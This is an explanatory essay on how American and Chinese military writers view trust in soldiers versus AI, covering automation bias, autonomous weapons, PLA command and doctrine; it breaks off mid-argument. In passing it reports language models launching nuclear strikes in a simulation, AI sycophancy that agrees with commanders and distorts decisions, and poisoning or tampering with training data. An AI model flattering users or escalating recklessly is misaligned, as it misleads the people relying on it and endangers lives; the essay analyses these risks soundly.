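# Trust in people and trust in machines in American and Chinese military thinking about AI

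## What trust and reliability mean in military AI

The American and Chinese militaries are both adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from scheduling repairs to picking out targets. Military and policy writers in the two countries disagree about whether soldiers or algorithms are less reliable in war, and they disagree just as much about what the other side believes. A common American view is that China's leaders trust machines because they distrust their own people. Chinese officials say that people must make the decisions in war, and they accuse the United States of handing those decisions to algorithms. Other researchers think both militaries doubt AI for similar reasons. These writers and officials do not always mean the same thing by "trust".

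### Reliability and trust

Reliability is how consistently a person or machine does its job under stated conditions, and a tester can in principle measure it. Trust is someone's willingness to depend on a person or machine whose performance they cannot fully check. A gunner who could verify every answer a machine gave before acting on it would not need to trust the machine.

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people use automatic systems, compares eight definitions of trust. The most widely used one centers on vulnerability, because trusting someone means exposing oneself to what they do. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior. An overworked operator may accept a machine's answer without trusting it much, and an operator who does trust the machine may have no time to switch it on. Similarly, an army that fears falling behind a rival may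 field a system that its own officers doubt.

An operator can trust a machine too much or too little. Suppose a program sorts radar tracks into friend and enemy and gets 90 out of 100 right, while an operator working alone gets 80.

- An operator who thinks the program is nearly perfect stops checking, accepts all 100 answers and makes 10 mistakes.
- An operator who thinks it is little better than a coin toss ignores it and makes 20.
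- An operator who thinks, correctly, that about one answer in ten is wrong goes along with the program by default but compares it with whatever else is to hand, such as a flight plan or a radio call. If those checks catch 4 of the 10 errors and spoil none of the good answers, 6 mistakes remain.

Lee and See's terms for the first two cases are overtrust and distrust. Calibrated trust, the third case, is trust that matches actual reliability.

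Suppose an enemy now jams the radar, and the program gets only 70 right. If the operator can still get 80 right by other means, she would do better alone. If she trusts the program as much as she did before, that same level of trust is now overtrust. This is why the definition of reliability needs the words "under stated conditions". Armies do most of their testing in peacetime, but in war an opponent tries to change the conditions.

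### Competence and loyalty

Two of the definitions of trust that Lee and See quote come from the sociologist Bernard Barber. One is the expectation that someone will do a job competently, and the other is the expectation that they will put another's interests before their own. In an army, these become trust in an officer's competence and loyalty.

The substitution thesis holds that China's leaders want AI to make up for officers whose competence or loyalty they doubt. These two doubts call for different remedies. Better information and advice may help a willing but mediocre officer, but they do nothing about disloyalty and might make a disloyal officer more dangerous. A leader worried about disloyalty would want machines that watch the officer or take the decision away from him. The thesis therefore combines two claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

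The idea of competence applies easily enough to machines. The idea of loyalty applies less easily, although an enemy can tamper with a program, and a program can end up pursuing a goal its owners didn't intend.

### Advice, weapons and the loop

Most of the dispute concerns two sorts of system. One is the decision support system, which is software that analyzes information and proposes options for a person to accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help staff find targets. A unit of the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven needed twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than two thousand.

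An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. That is close to the Pentagon's own wording in its directive on such weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the three positions a person can occupy:

| Position of the human | What the person does |
|---|---|
| In the loop (semi-autonomous) | Selects the target or group of targets; the weapon engages only those |
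| On the loop (supervised) | Watches the weapon choose and engage, and can halt it |
| Out of the loop (fully autonomous) | Activates the weapon; it needs nobody after that |

A "fire and forget" missile falls in the first row because a person picks the target, even though nobody steers the missile after launch. Senior US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing weapons in the third row. In a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to power such weapons, but allowed that they might prove critical to national defense, so he was objecting to the AI's current reliability rather than to autonomy itself.

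The labels describe who chooses and who can stop the weapon, but not how much thought that person gives to the choice. Two American air defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, each have a mode in which the machine ranks threats and waits for a person to fire, and another in which it fires by itself unless a person stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that the Patriot was in the first mode during some of its friendly-fire incidents in 2003. An operator approved firing on a track that the system had misidentified, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the friendly fire.

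### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

What went wrong with those operators has a name. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can be an error of commission, as with the Patriot, or one of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin sort the possible outcomes like this:

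| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

The table needs careful reading because someone who follows a 90 percent accurate system into one of its errors has not necessarily shown bias. If they had nothing else to go on, following it was the sensible choice. Kahn and colleagues had people identify aircraft and then offered them advice. To avoid counting sensible choices as bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

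Making machines more accurate does not eliminate automation bias and may increase it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. However, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people grew more wary of algorithms as the stakes rose. War involves both high stakes and increasingly accurate machines, so one cannot deduce from first principles whether soldiers will trust machines too much or too little.

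### Technological and unintended risk

Technological risk is the risk that a system fails or behaves differently from its design. The Patriot is the standard example: in 2003 it twice misclassified coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. (It is not a pure example. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures.)

Unintended risk is the risk of consequences nobody chose, such as escalation or civilian deaths, which can occur even when a system works as designed. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to a study of two air defense systems by Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, under extreme stress and already fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending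 toward them.

The categories overlap because a technical failure can set off a crisis. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes how a poorly trained system could give leaders bad information and lead them to escalate unintentionally. The distinction is still useful because building a better machine can reduce technological risk but would not have saved the passengers on Flight 655.

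### How the two militaries are commanded

In the United States, elected civilians control the armed forces. The president is commander in chief, and a civilian secretary runs the defense department. Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, writes that this control reaches the ranks through the national security strategy, which each administration publishes and on which the military bases its own strategies. Military lawyers and State Department advisers work beside senior commanders, but a single officer decides and answers for the result, a principle called unity of command.

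Mission command addresses how much that officer should leave to subordinates. It means giving them an aim and letting them decide how to reach it, an idea that comes from the nineteenth-century Prussian army. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine manual on command, supports this approach because no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important choice in a battle, and the officer on the spot often sees more. The method depends on trust, which the Army bases on "professional competence, character, and commitment", a standard that covers both of Barber's expectations. Commanders delegate more to people who have proved themselves, and they keep tighter control of operations that need close timing, such as an air assault. The manual also makes a point directly relevant to AI, that war is not a mechanical process that machines can precisely control.

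China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Communist Party, not a national army in the usual sense. The party commands it through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission had seven members in 2022. After successive purges it has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, and the party leadership's October 2026 meeting announced no replacements, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that Zhang also holds a post overseeing discipline within the military.

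Below the commission, the party is present at every level. Lim explains that units from the regiment upward have a party committee, whose standing committee of five or six leading members settles all major issues, including military ones. The commander leads the unit with a political commissar, an officer of equal standing who is responsible for party policy, discipline, political education and morale. The commissar usually serves as secretary of the committee and the commander as deputy secretary. Major decisions need consensus between the two, according to T2COM (2025), a U.S. Army paper on PLA political officers. In an emergency, the commander may decide alone and report to the committee afterwards. Battalions and companies have more junior political officers.

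The commissar also gives the commander's superior an opinion of the commander's performance, which is why critics call the system a watchdog. It is not clear that this amounts to distrust. Many commissars began their careers on the command track, and some senior officers have moved between the two posts. In a University of Tokyo working paper, Lim (2024) notes that some scholars think the commander has always been the senior partner in practice. Still, according to Lim, Xi's reforms reorganized much of the PLA but left party committees and commissars largely as they were. PLA writers also openly criticize their own officers' ability to command.

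The PLA wants to bring AI into this structure, a process it calls intelligentization. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) describes this as the last of three stages. Mechanization meant fielding modern equipment, and informatization meant linking it through networks. Intelligentization means building AI and related technologies into the whole force. In 2020 China set a goal of speeding up all three together by 2027, instead of finishing one before starting the next.

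### What counts as evidence

Nobody can observe directly what a military believes, so researchers infer it from five main kinds of material.

Official writing includes doctrine, speeches and, in China, the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. It shows what leaders want officers to think, or want outsiders to believe they think, but it is weak evidence of what officers do. The U.S. Army conceded in *ADP 6-0* that it had used "mission command" to label several different things and so eroded the idea. The same year, the general in charge of Army training made it a priority to emphasize mission command from initial training to the battlefield, according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*. Armies seldom promote what their officers already do, so this emphasis suggests that officers were not consistently practicing mission command.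 The same caution applies to Chinese exhortations.

Procurement notices show what a military is trying to buy. Stokes cites a study of 343 PLA equipment contracts that found seven areas of AI investment, including command and control, automated target recognition, and maintenance and logistics. A contract does not show that the product arrived, that it worked or that anyone was willing to use it. It is also poor evidence of motive, because a military might order the same decision aid whether it distrusts its officers or wants to help good ones work faster.

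Surveys record stated attitudes, and soldiers may give the answer they think their superiors want. Experiments do better because they measure whether people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them, and random assignment lets researchers isolate the cause. But they sacrifice realism. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, earned them a little course credit and put no lives at stake.

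A military's conduct in war and in exercises is the best evidence of how much it will risk by relying on a machine. But commanders also rely on machines because they are rushed or have no alternative, and outsiders rarely learn what the operator saw on the screen. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so there is little Chinese wartime conduct to examine.

Far more of this is public for the United States than for China. Congress requires the Pentagon to report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify Congress of changes to the directive and of any waivers. Not all of that reaches the public, but much else does, including the findings on the Patriot and the *Vincennes*. Stokes found little open information on specific AI systems in service in China, and software does not show up in satellite photographs the way a missile launcher does.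 A simple count of known accidents would therefore make the United States look more careless than China, partly because the United States publishes more.

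## The American account: China trusts machines because it distrusts its people

In December 2015 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, gave a speech in Washington about keeping America's military lead over Russia and China. That lead had rested for decades on guided weapons, and both rivals were catching up. Work wanted a "third offset strategy" built on AI and autonomy. (The first two, both aimed at the Soviet Union, were built on battlefield nuclear weapons and then on guided weapons.) The transcript, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), states the American account bluntly. Authoritarian regimes that believe people are "weaknesses in the machine", Work said, "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

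Work called this a hypothesis about authoritarian regimes in general. He cited Soviet plans from the Cold War to support it. He had also quoted Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, who expected to see robotic units that could fight independently. The only thing he said about China was that it was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. The claim about China is therefore an inference from its type of government.

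Work said American forces would use machines to make people more effective. He liked the example of a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and machines. He said only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except where people are too slow. Israel's Iron Dome already automatically ignores rockets headed for empty ground, and he thought cyber defense would have to be automatic too. He expected tech-savvy people raised in a democracy to beat those raised under an authoritarian regime. One of his examples of American initiative was a submarine crew who, bored on a long patrol, built a device to find which candies had peanut butter inside by measuring their electrical resistance.

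Work was less sure that this advantage would last. Asked whether the United States had something its rivals could not copy, he claimed only "a marked advantage as we start", and said it would be a problem if those rivals learned to empower junior leaders better than the Americans did.

Work gave a second reason at a Washington Post event covered by the NZ Herald. He said weapons that act independently might appeal to authoritarian regimes because they limit the ability to act to a handful of leaders. This motive is different from distrust, since a dictator who trusted his officers might still want to decide everything himself.

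A third argument concerns what happens when communications fail. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Democracy's Tactical Advantage*, Work predicted that American troops would carry on under mission command if both sides lost their networks. General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking US officer, added that Western forces mostly use datalinks to let everyone see the same picture, while a country he declined to name uses them to send orders to individual units. If an enemy cuts those links, the units don't know what to do.

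These points make a stronger argument together. A government that expects jamming has to let someone or something act without orders. If it doesn't trust its officers with that freedom, a machine programmed in advance is the obvious alternative. That would explain why a government so attached to control might hand some of it to a machine.

### The Soviet precedent

Work said he knew how authoritarian regimes would behave because of the Soviet "reconnaissance strike complex", which "was going to be completely automated". The term refers to a network connecting the sensors that find targets to the weapons that hit them. Work gave no source for the claim about automation, and earlier in the same speech he had used the term as the Soviet name for America's guided weapons. The two countries' ideas are closely related. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, an essay on American defense planning,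 traces Work's third offset back through the "network-centric warfare" of the 1990s to the Soviet concept of the 1980s.

It is hard to treat the Soviet version as a symptom of distrust without treating the American version the same way. Even if Soviet planners did want full automation, the need for speed could explain why. Any government that needs to hit a tank column before it moves has a reason to cut out human delay, and Work accepted the same reasoning for air defense.

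Nuclear forces are a better test because a disloyal officer could do so much harm there. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, discusses two Soviet cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). One is Perimeter, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation. Researchers disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but most accounts go roughly like this:

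1. Perimeter detects a nuclear attack and notifies the General Staff.
2. It waits for a response.
3. If none comes, it transfers launch authority to local commanders and fires communication rockets that carry the launch order.

Perimeter automated more than its American counterpart, which delivered a launch order automatically but needed a human to start the process. However, Perimeter sent its order to people, and it gave local commanders an authority they did not normally have. This design makes more sense as insurance against an attack that killed the leadership than as the choice of a government whose main worry was that those commanders would disobey.

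The other case is the false alarm of 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system showed incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The Soviets had left a mid-ranking officer able to overrule the machine. Soviet history therefore supports Work's point about the desire for automation, but gives little evidence that distrust of soldiers caused it.

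### Why an autocrat might prefer machines

The argument doesn't depend on the Soviet case. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz wrote that autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place", so handing some military decisions to algorithms is "inherently attractive" to them. His 2026 article explains this reasoning in more detail.

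An autocrat needs an army for protection, but the army is also the group best able to overthrow him. Autocrats respond by promoting officers for loyalty instead of merit and stopping any rival center of power from forming, which political scientists call coup-proofing. This makes the army worse at fighting. Machines let a ruler rely on fewer people. To use a squadron of fighters today, he must put armed pilots in the air, and in theory those pilots could attack him. If the aircraft are robotic, a small group of loyalists can run them from a command post that the regime controls, with no pilots aboard who might join a mutiny or refuse to fire on a crowd.

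Horowitz thinks autocrats may hesitate at first to delegate power to machines because they like to centralize it. Other things being equal, he expects their distrust of their own people to outweigh this reluctance.

Many autocrats build several armed forces and set them to watch each other, and a single AI-enabled command would undermine that arrangement. Leninist regimes such as China's tend not to rely on rival forces, so they have less to lose from centralizing, and Horowitz concludes that they would be even more prone to do so.

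He extends the argument to nuclear weapons. A ruler may fear that soldiers who secretly oppose him would disobey a launch order, and removing people from the chain of command leaves fewer who could refuse. Autocrats might therefore accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces. But Horowitz gives more weight to how confident a country is that its weapons would survive a first strike. On that reasoning, North Korea or even Pakistan might be tempted to automate because its arsenal is vulnerable, and in Pakistan's case this would have little to do with how the country is governed.

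Governments of every kind have other reasons to automate, as Horowitz pointed out in 2018. Democracies want to keep their soldiers out of danger. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, struggle to recruit and would like to replace people with equipment. Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries, including that of the United States, have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He is presumably counting supervised systems such as AEGIS in its automatic mode. Owning such weapons is therefore almost no evidence of whether a government trusts its soldiers.

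Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, applies the argument to Chinese command. PLA researchers hope eventually to build a "command brain", an AI system that would help run a battle, though they think it is a long way off. If corruption continues to plague the PLA's high ranks, Nouwens writes, its leaders could seek AI-enabled command "as a means to overcome potential disloyalty". This is a conditional forecast, not a finding about what China's leaders now intend. It also moves from corruption to disloyalty, which are not quite the same. A general who sells promotions may have no intention of defying Xi, although Xi might reasonably doubt his loyalty.

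Nouwens also describes a use of AI that addresses doubts about competence rather than loyalty. Simulations would train a force that lacks experience of war and would also produce data for the command brain.

### When distrust tips the decision

The argument can be made exact. Suppose a leader must assign a task to an officer or a machine. Let *L* be the loss to the leader from a serious error, *h* the chance that the human makes one, and *m* the chance that the machine does. Let *D* be the expected cost of disloyalty, meaning the chance that the officer turns on the leader multiplied by the damage if he does. The leader should choose the machine when

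*m* × *L* < *h* × *L* + *D*

Here is an example with invented numbers. An error costs 100, the officer errs 5 percent of the time and the machine 8 percent.

| Expected cost of disloyalty | Total cost of the officer | Total cost of the machine | Better choice for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 8 | Officer |
| 5 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 | Machine |

The leader switches to the machine when the loss from disloyalty exceeds 3, which is the extra loss from the machine's errors. He does so even though the machine is worse at the job. A general who cared only about winning the battle would keep the officer in both rows.

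As the machine improves, a leader with a disloyalty cost of 5 will adopt it once its error rate drops below 10 percent, and one with a cost of 1 will wait until it drops below 6 percent. A leader with no worries about loyalty will wait until it drops below 5 percent, when the machine is better than the officer. So distrust gives a leader a reason to automate earlier. Once machines are clearly better than people at some task, the inequality favors automation under any government, and the use of a machine is no longer much evidence about trust.

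Coup-proofing complicates this, because a ruler can reduce disloyalty by promoting loyal but mediocre officers. Say this cuts the harm from disloyalty from 5 to 1 but raises the officers' error rate from 5 to 8 percent. The total harm is now 9 with the officer and still 8 with the machine. The ruler has largely solved his loyalty problem but still wants the machine because his officers are incompetent. In this way, both halves of the substitution thesis could be true, and outsiders would find it difficult to separate them.

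The choice also depends on the stakes. If an error means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 and disloyalty still adds 5, the expected loss is 55 with the original officer and 80 with the machine, so the ruler should keep the officer. Horowitz's nuclear argument works only if the ruler's fear of a refused order grows along with the harm from a mistaken launch. It might, since a ruler could think that a deterrent his officers won't fire doesn't deter anyone. But an accidental nuclear war would also be very bad for him.

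### Whether machines are any more loyal

A military that relies on machines still has to trust the people who write their software, choose their training data, maintain them and load their targets. A disloyal pilot can turn one aircraft against the regime, but a disloyal programmer with access to shared code might be able to disable a whole fleet. An enemy could do the same by hacking the system or poisoning its training data.

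The inequality therefore needs another term on the machine's side for the expected loss from sabotage and tampering. In the second row of the table the machine was ahead by 2, so if that loss is more than 2, the leader should keep the officer. This objection weakens the American account without refuting it. A few hundred engineers may be easier to vet than tens of thousands of officers, and putting loyalists in a command post, as Horowitz describes, is an attempt to exploit that difference. Whether replacing officers with machines is worthwhile depends on how well the party can check the engineers' work.

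A second objection is that the party may not want to give power to anything it can't discipline. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, argues in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) that Chinese leaders have historically prized centralized control of the army and may be reluctant to give it up to individual humans, "let alone machines". The party's usual methods of discipline, such as commissars' reports and prison sentences, have no effect on a program. Nouwens also lists political risk among the obstacles to AI-enabled command, alongside bias, unreliable systems and a shortage of good data and talent.

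Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other militaries to remove people from decisions. She expected it to keep humans in or on the loop in the near term for technical reasons, but she also found that Chinese writers discussed meaningful human control less than American ones did. She was almost certain that Xi Jinping would stay in the loop on nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

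That last prediction is compatible with Horowitz's argument, because a distrustful autocrat would want a system in which the ruler is the only person left in the loop. The American account and its critics can therefore both accept that China will keep "a human" in charge. They disagree about whether that human is a colonel who can say no or the chairman of the Central Military Commission.

A simpler explanation for China's interest in military AI is that China wants to catch up with the United States and overtake it. Kania reports that fear of falling behind the American military was one of the PLA's main motives, and Kania (2025) places its work on AI in a line of reforms going back to the 1990s, long before Xi took power. Three years after his speech, Work himself said in Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS' Work on China's Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages* (2018) that China wanted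 to operate from technological superiority and hoped that AI, robotic vehicles and swarms would let it leap past the United States. Kania's 2020 paper suggests that announcing the third offset may have led China to redouble its efforts. If so, Work's strategy helped cause some of the behavior that his hypothesis attributes to distrust.

### Headquarters or the junior officer

The American account usually assumes that AI will move decisions up the chain of command, but AI could also move them down. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* collects several specialists' views on which is more likely.

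The case for centralized command starts with AI's ability to bring information from an entire war zone into one headquarters. Someone also has to coordinate missiles and cyber attacks launched from thousands of miles apart, and large models run best in big server farms. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, sees "a perfectly coherent argument" for an all-powerful theater commander, whose forces can be quite lethal when everything goes right.

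Drones and missiles have made large headquarters easy targets in Ukraine, and even commanders in a bunker deep inside China would rely on links to ships and aircraft that an enemy could jam. The PLA's own doctrine is to win by breaking such connections in the enemy's forces. These risks favor putting AI near the front, where the same technology that lets generals micromanage could give a captain the planning capacity of a headquarters. Kaushal suggests that a small command post could use AI to plan complex operations without a large staff, and one American firm has already tested image recognition on portable computers linked to satellites.

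It is unclear which of these China will choose. Kevin Pollpeter of CNA, an American research organization, says that PLA writing on networked warfare favors pushing authority down to the lowest levels. In much of the PLA's writing on AI, the machine generates options, as a chief of staff would, and the commander decides. Pollpeter doubts that the PLA will put these ideas into practice, since it is a party army and Xi has, if anything, strengthened the commissars. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, also says that Xi's concentration of power and insistence on party discipline conflict with the mission command that China's military doctrine prescribes.

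Kaushal notes that the PLA, in its self-criticism, faults lower-ranking officers for coping badly with uncertainty, and Breaking Defense concludes that China's top leaders will be reluctant to delegate. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND, another American research organization, says it is too early to tell whether they will, because outsiders don't know how much weight the leadership gives to writers who want to give the front line more authority.

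Authoritarian armies have decentralized before. Breaking Defense, reporting on Work's speech in 2015, noted that Imperial Germany invented infiltration tactics, in which small teams slipped through enemy lines on their own initiative. Nazi Germany then added tanks and radios and defeated more rigid French and British commanders. A regime can suppress political dissent and still trust its officers to make their own decisions in battle. The United States, for its part, is not a model of decentralization. It runs air campaigns from huge operations centers, and Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, complained that it keeps building more expensive and complicated communications systems that don't connect with each other.

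### What the account predicts

If distrust drives Chinese automation, it should leave different traces from those of speed or rivalry with the United States.

| What to look for | If distrust of officers is the cause | If speed or rivalry is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that China automates first | Those where disloyalty would do most harm, such as nuclear launch or the command of large forces | Those too fast for people, such as missile defense and cyber defense |
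| Quality of the machine | Can be worse than the officer it replaces | At least as good as the officer, or much faster |
| Officers' freedom to reject its output | Shrinks, or superiors monitor every rejection | Stays the same or grows |
| Timing of new demand | Follows purges and other signs of disloyalty | Follows advances in technology or American programs |
| Other countries | Autocracies automate earlier than democracies with similar technology | Type of government makes little difference |

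The row about officers' freedom is the most useful for telling a worry about loyalty from a worry about competence, because advice that an officer can ignore does not restrain him. If the PLA bought mainly advisory systems, that would fit a worry about competence much better than one about loyalty. Software that reported on the officer, or sent orders straight to his weapons, would be better evidence for Work and Horowitz's view.

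Comparisons between China and the United States also have to account for differences in technology. If the Americans automate a task first because their AI is better, that doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about what each government would do with equally good AI. The timing of automation is also hard to interpret, because Xi has purged the PLA's leadership in the same years that AI has advanced fastest.

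## The Chinese official account: people decide wars, and the United States hands decisions to algorithms

Chinese officials and military writers say the PLA has always held that people decide wars, and they describe AI as a tool for commanders. They deny that China wants machines to take over from its soldiers, and say it is the United States that is giving algorithms power over life and death.

### People over weapons

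The doctrine goes back to lectures that Mao Zedong gave in 1938, a year into Japan's full-scale invasion of China. Some Chinese thought defeat was certain because China could not match Japan's army and economy. In *On Protracted War*, printed in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao called this a mechanical view of war. Weapons were important, he said, but "it is people, not things, that are decisive".

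Mao reasoned that people have to wield military and economic power. He argued that in Japan a small minority wielded it through coercion, while China could hope to have most of its own people, foreign opinion and even many Japanese on its side. He expected a long war to wear down Japan's finances and morale and give China time to build new armies and war industries. But he did not think courage could replace weapons, and he expected China to struggle to mount a counteroffensive until it was better equipped.

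A 2023 *PLA Daily* article on "people's war" repeats, almost word for word, Mao's claim that people, not things, are the main factor in victory or defeat. The Communist Party's 2022 congress had called for developing the strategy and tactics of people's war, and the article warns against the trap of fighting the way the enemy does.

However, Mao was comparing millions of peasants, soldiers and sympathizers with guns and factories, while Chinese writers on AI are usually comparing a commander with software. Mao's argument is therefore of little use to them. Whether a population supports a war has no bearing on whether a colonel or a program is better at choosing between two routes of attack. Someone could agree with Mao that morale wins wars and still leave targeting to machines.

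Jia Yushu (2020) of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences makes a related complaint in *现代化战争中的人和装备* ("People and Equipment in Modern War"). Jia accepts that people are decisive as abstract philosophy but finds the principle laughable as a guide to practice, because there are many kinds of people and equipment and no formula covers them all. Jia wants anyone who uses the slogan to explain first which people they mean.

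### "Humans plan and AI executes"

*PLA Daily* has applied the doctrine to AI for years. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Jaehwan Lim, 2026) quotes a 2018 article from the newspaper that says the human is still the "leading factor" in war. Lim finds that the newspaper now insists on the commander's final authority more often than it did then.

One of the clearest statements appeared on December 31, 2024. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, summarizes it. The PLA's preferred model, according to the article, is one where "humans plan and AI executes". It gives four main reasons:

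- AI has no self-awareness. It cannot reflect on what it has done, whereas a commander can see that a plan is failing and change it.
- AI works within the limits of its algorithms and seldom does anything original. A commander can improvise and exploit an enemy's weakness.
- AI is a black box. Since nobody can see how it reaches a conclusion, a person has to be there to guard against errors.
- AI cannot take responsibility for a decision.

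The first three are claims about performance, so they could be false, or become false as AI improves. The first is weak as it stands, because a chess program revises its plan after every move without having self-awareness. The third is stronger, but it helps only if the person has another way to notice the error.

The slogan "humans plan and AI executes" also covers two arrangements. In one, a decision support system advises the commander, who makes the final decision. In the other, the commander makes a plan and the machine carries it out. That might include choosing individual targets, so the slogan doesn't rule out autonomous weapons.

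Some PLA writers want machines that need less human help to carry out orders. A contributor to *PLA Daily* (2023) complained that uncrewed aircraft and vehicles were not intelligent enough to fight alongside crewed ones. The contributor wanted the uncrewed craft to hold formation and avoid threats automatically, and to carry out orders from the crewed craft with relative autonomy. People would still give the orders, but they would have less control over how the machines carried them out.

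The New Year's Eve article also claims that even autonomous missile defenses typically rely on human operators for final decisions. But the American Patriot and AEGIS systems each have a mode that does not require an operator's final decision.

### An essay on general AI

Three weeks later *PLA Daily* gave a full page to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence. Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, are much less sure that machines are inferior. Both work at China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

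The essay asks five questions.

1. *Is AGI just a way of improving existing weapons?* Rong and Hu think it would do far more, partly because it would speed up science itself.
2. *Will it end war?* Some wars start because one side misjudges the other, and AGI could prevent some of those mistakes. But it could also make leaders overconfident. If it favors the attacker, the best defense is to strike first, which makes war more likely.
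3. *Will it be the ultimate deterrent?* If AGI has no authority to fire, it deters less. If it has that authority, machines hold the power of life and death. Rong and Hu leave this dilemma open. They mention an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in a simulation, even from a neutral posture. (They credit Cornell, but the researchers came from Stanford and other American institutions.)
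4. *Will it change the nature of war?* War will still mean forcing an enemy to submit. But AGI could manipulate what people believe, and so control their will to fight.
5. *Will it overturn the theory of war?* It might improve the theory, but Rong and Hu think it cannot grasp the practical side of war.

Unlike the New Year's Eve article, they concede that AGI does "make fewer mistakes than humans" at a practical level and that language models can already offer views with some originality. They also doubt that people will be able to control something more intelligent than themselves.

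Rong and Hu still want humans in control because AI learns from people and will never be free of bias, and because people may misuse it in moments of passion. The essay's translator finds the second reason strange, since passion is a human failing and seems like a reason to keep people away from the controls. It makes more sense if "human control" means supervision by an institution, which can restrain an impulsive individual. Either way, Rong and Hu expect the machine to make fewer mistakes than the people controlling it.

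### Machines that flatter commanders

In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the article blamed how developers train these models, including their use of human feedback. If people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, a model learns to agree. In a headquarters, sycophancy could distort assessments, hide alternatives and confirm a choice the commander has already made.

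An example with invented numbers shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the enemy will attack from the north, and an independent adviser who is right nine times out of ten expects this too. The odds of 60 to 40 become 60 × 0.9 to 40 × 0.1, or 54 to 4, so the commander should now be about 93 percent sure.

Suppose the adviser is a program that repeats whatever the commander already thinks. Its agreement adds no information, so the chance is still 60 percent. But a commander who mistakes the program for an independent adviser will be 93 percent sure, and may leave the south undefended.

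The example is a problem for the doctrine that people must decide, because the commander made the final decision himself and the machine still corrupted it. Human authority is a useful check only if the human has information or judgment that the machine hasn't already influenced.

The concern also appears outside China. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), a paper in *Global Policy*, examines the same tendency in the decision support systems that militaries use for targeting and planning.

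### The responsibility argument

The argument from responsibility is the only one of the four that does not depend on how well machines perform. Lim cites a 2025 *PLA Daily* article which holds that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Decisions in war get people killed, so someone must answer for them.
2. To answer for a decision, one must be able to recognize it as one's own, explain it and suffer the consequences.
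3. A machine can't do this.
4. Therefore a machine cannot be responsible for a decision in war.
5. Therefore a human must make the final decision.

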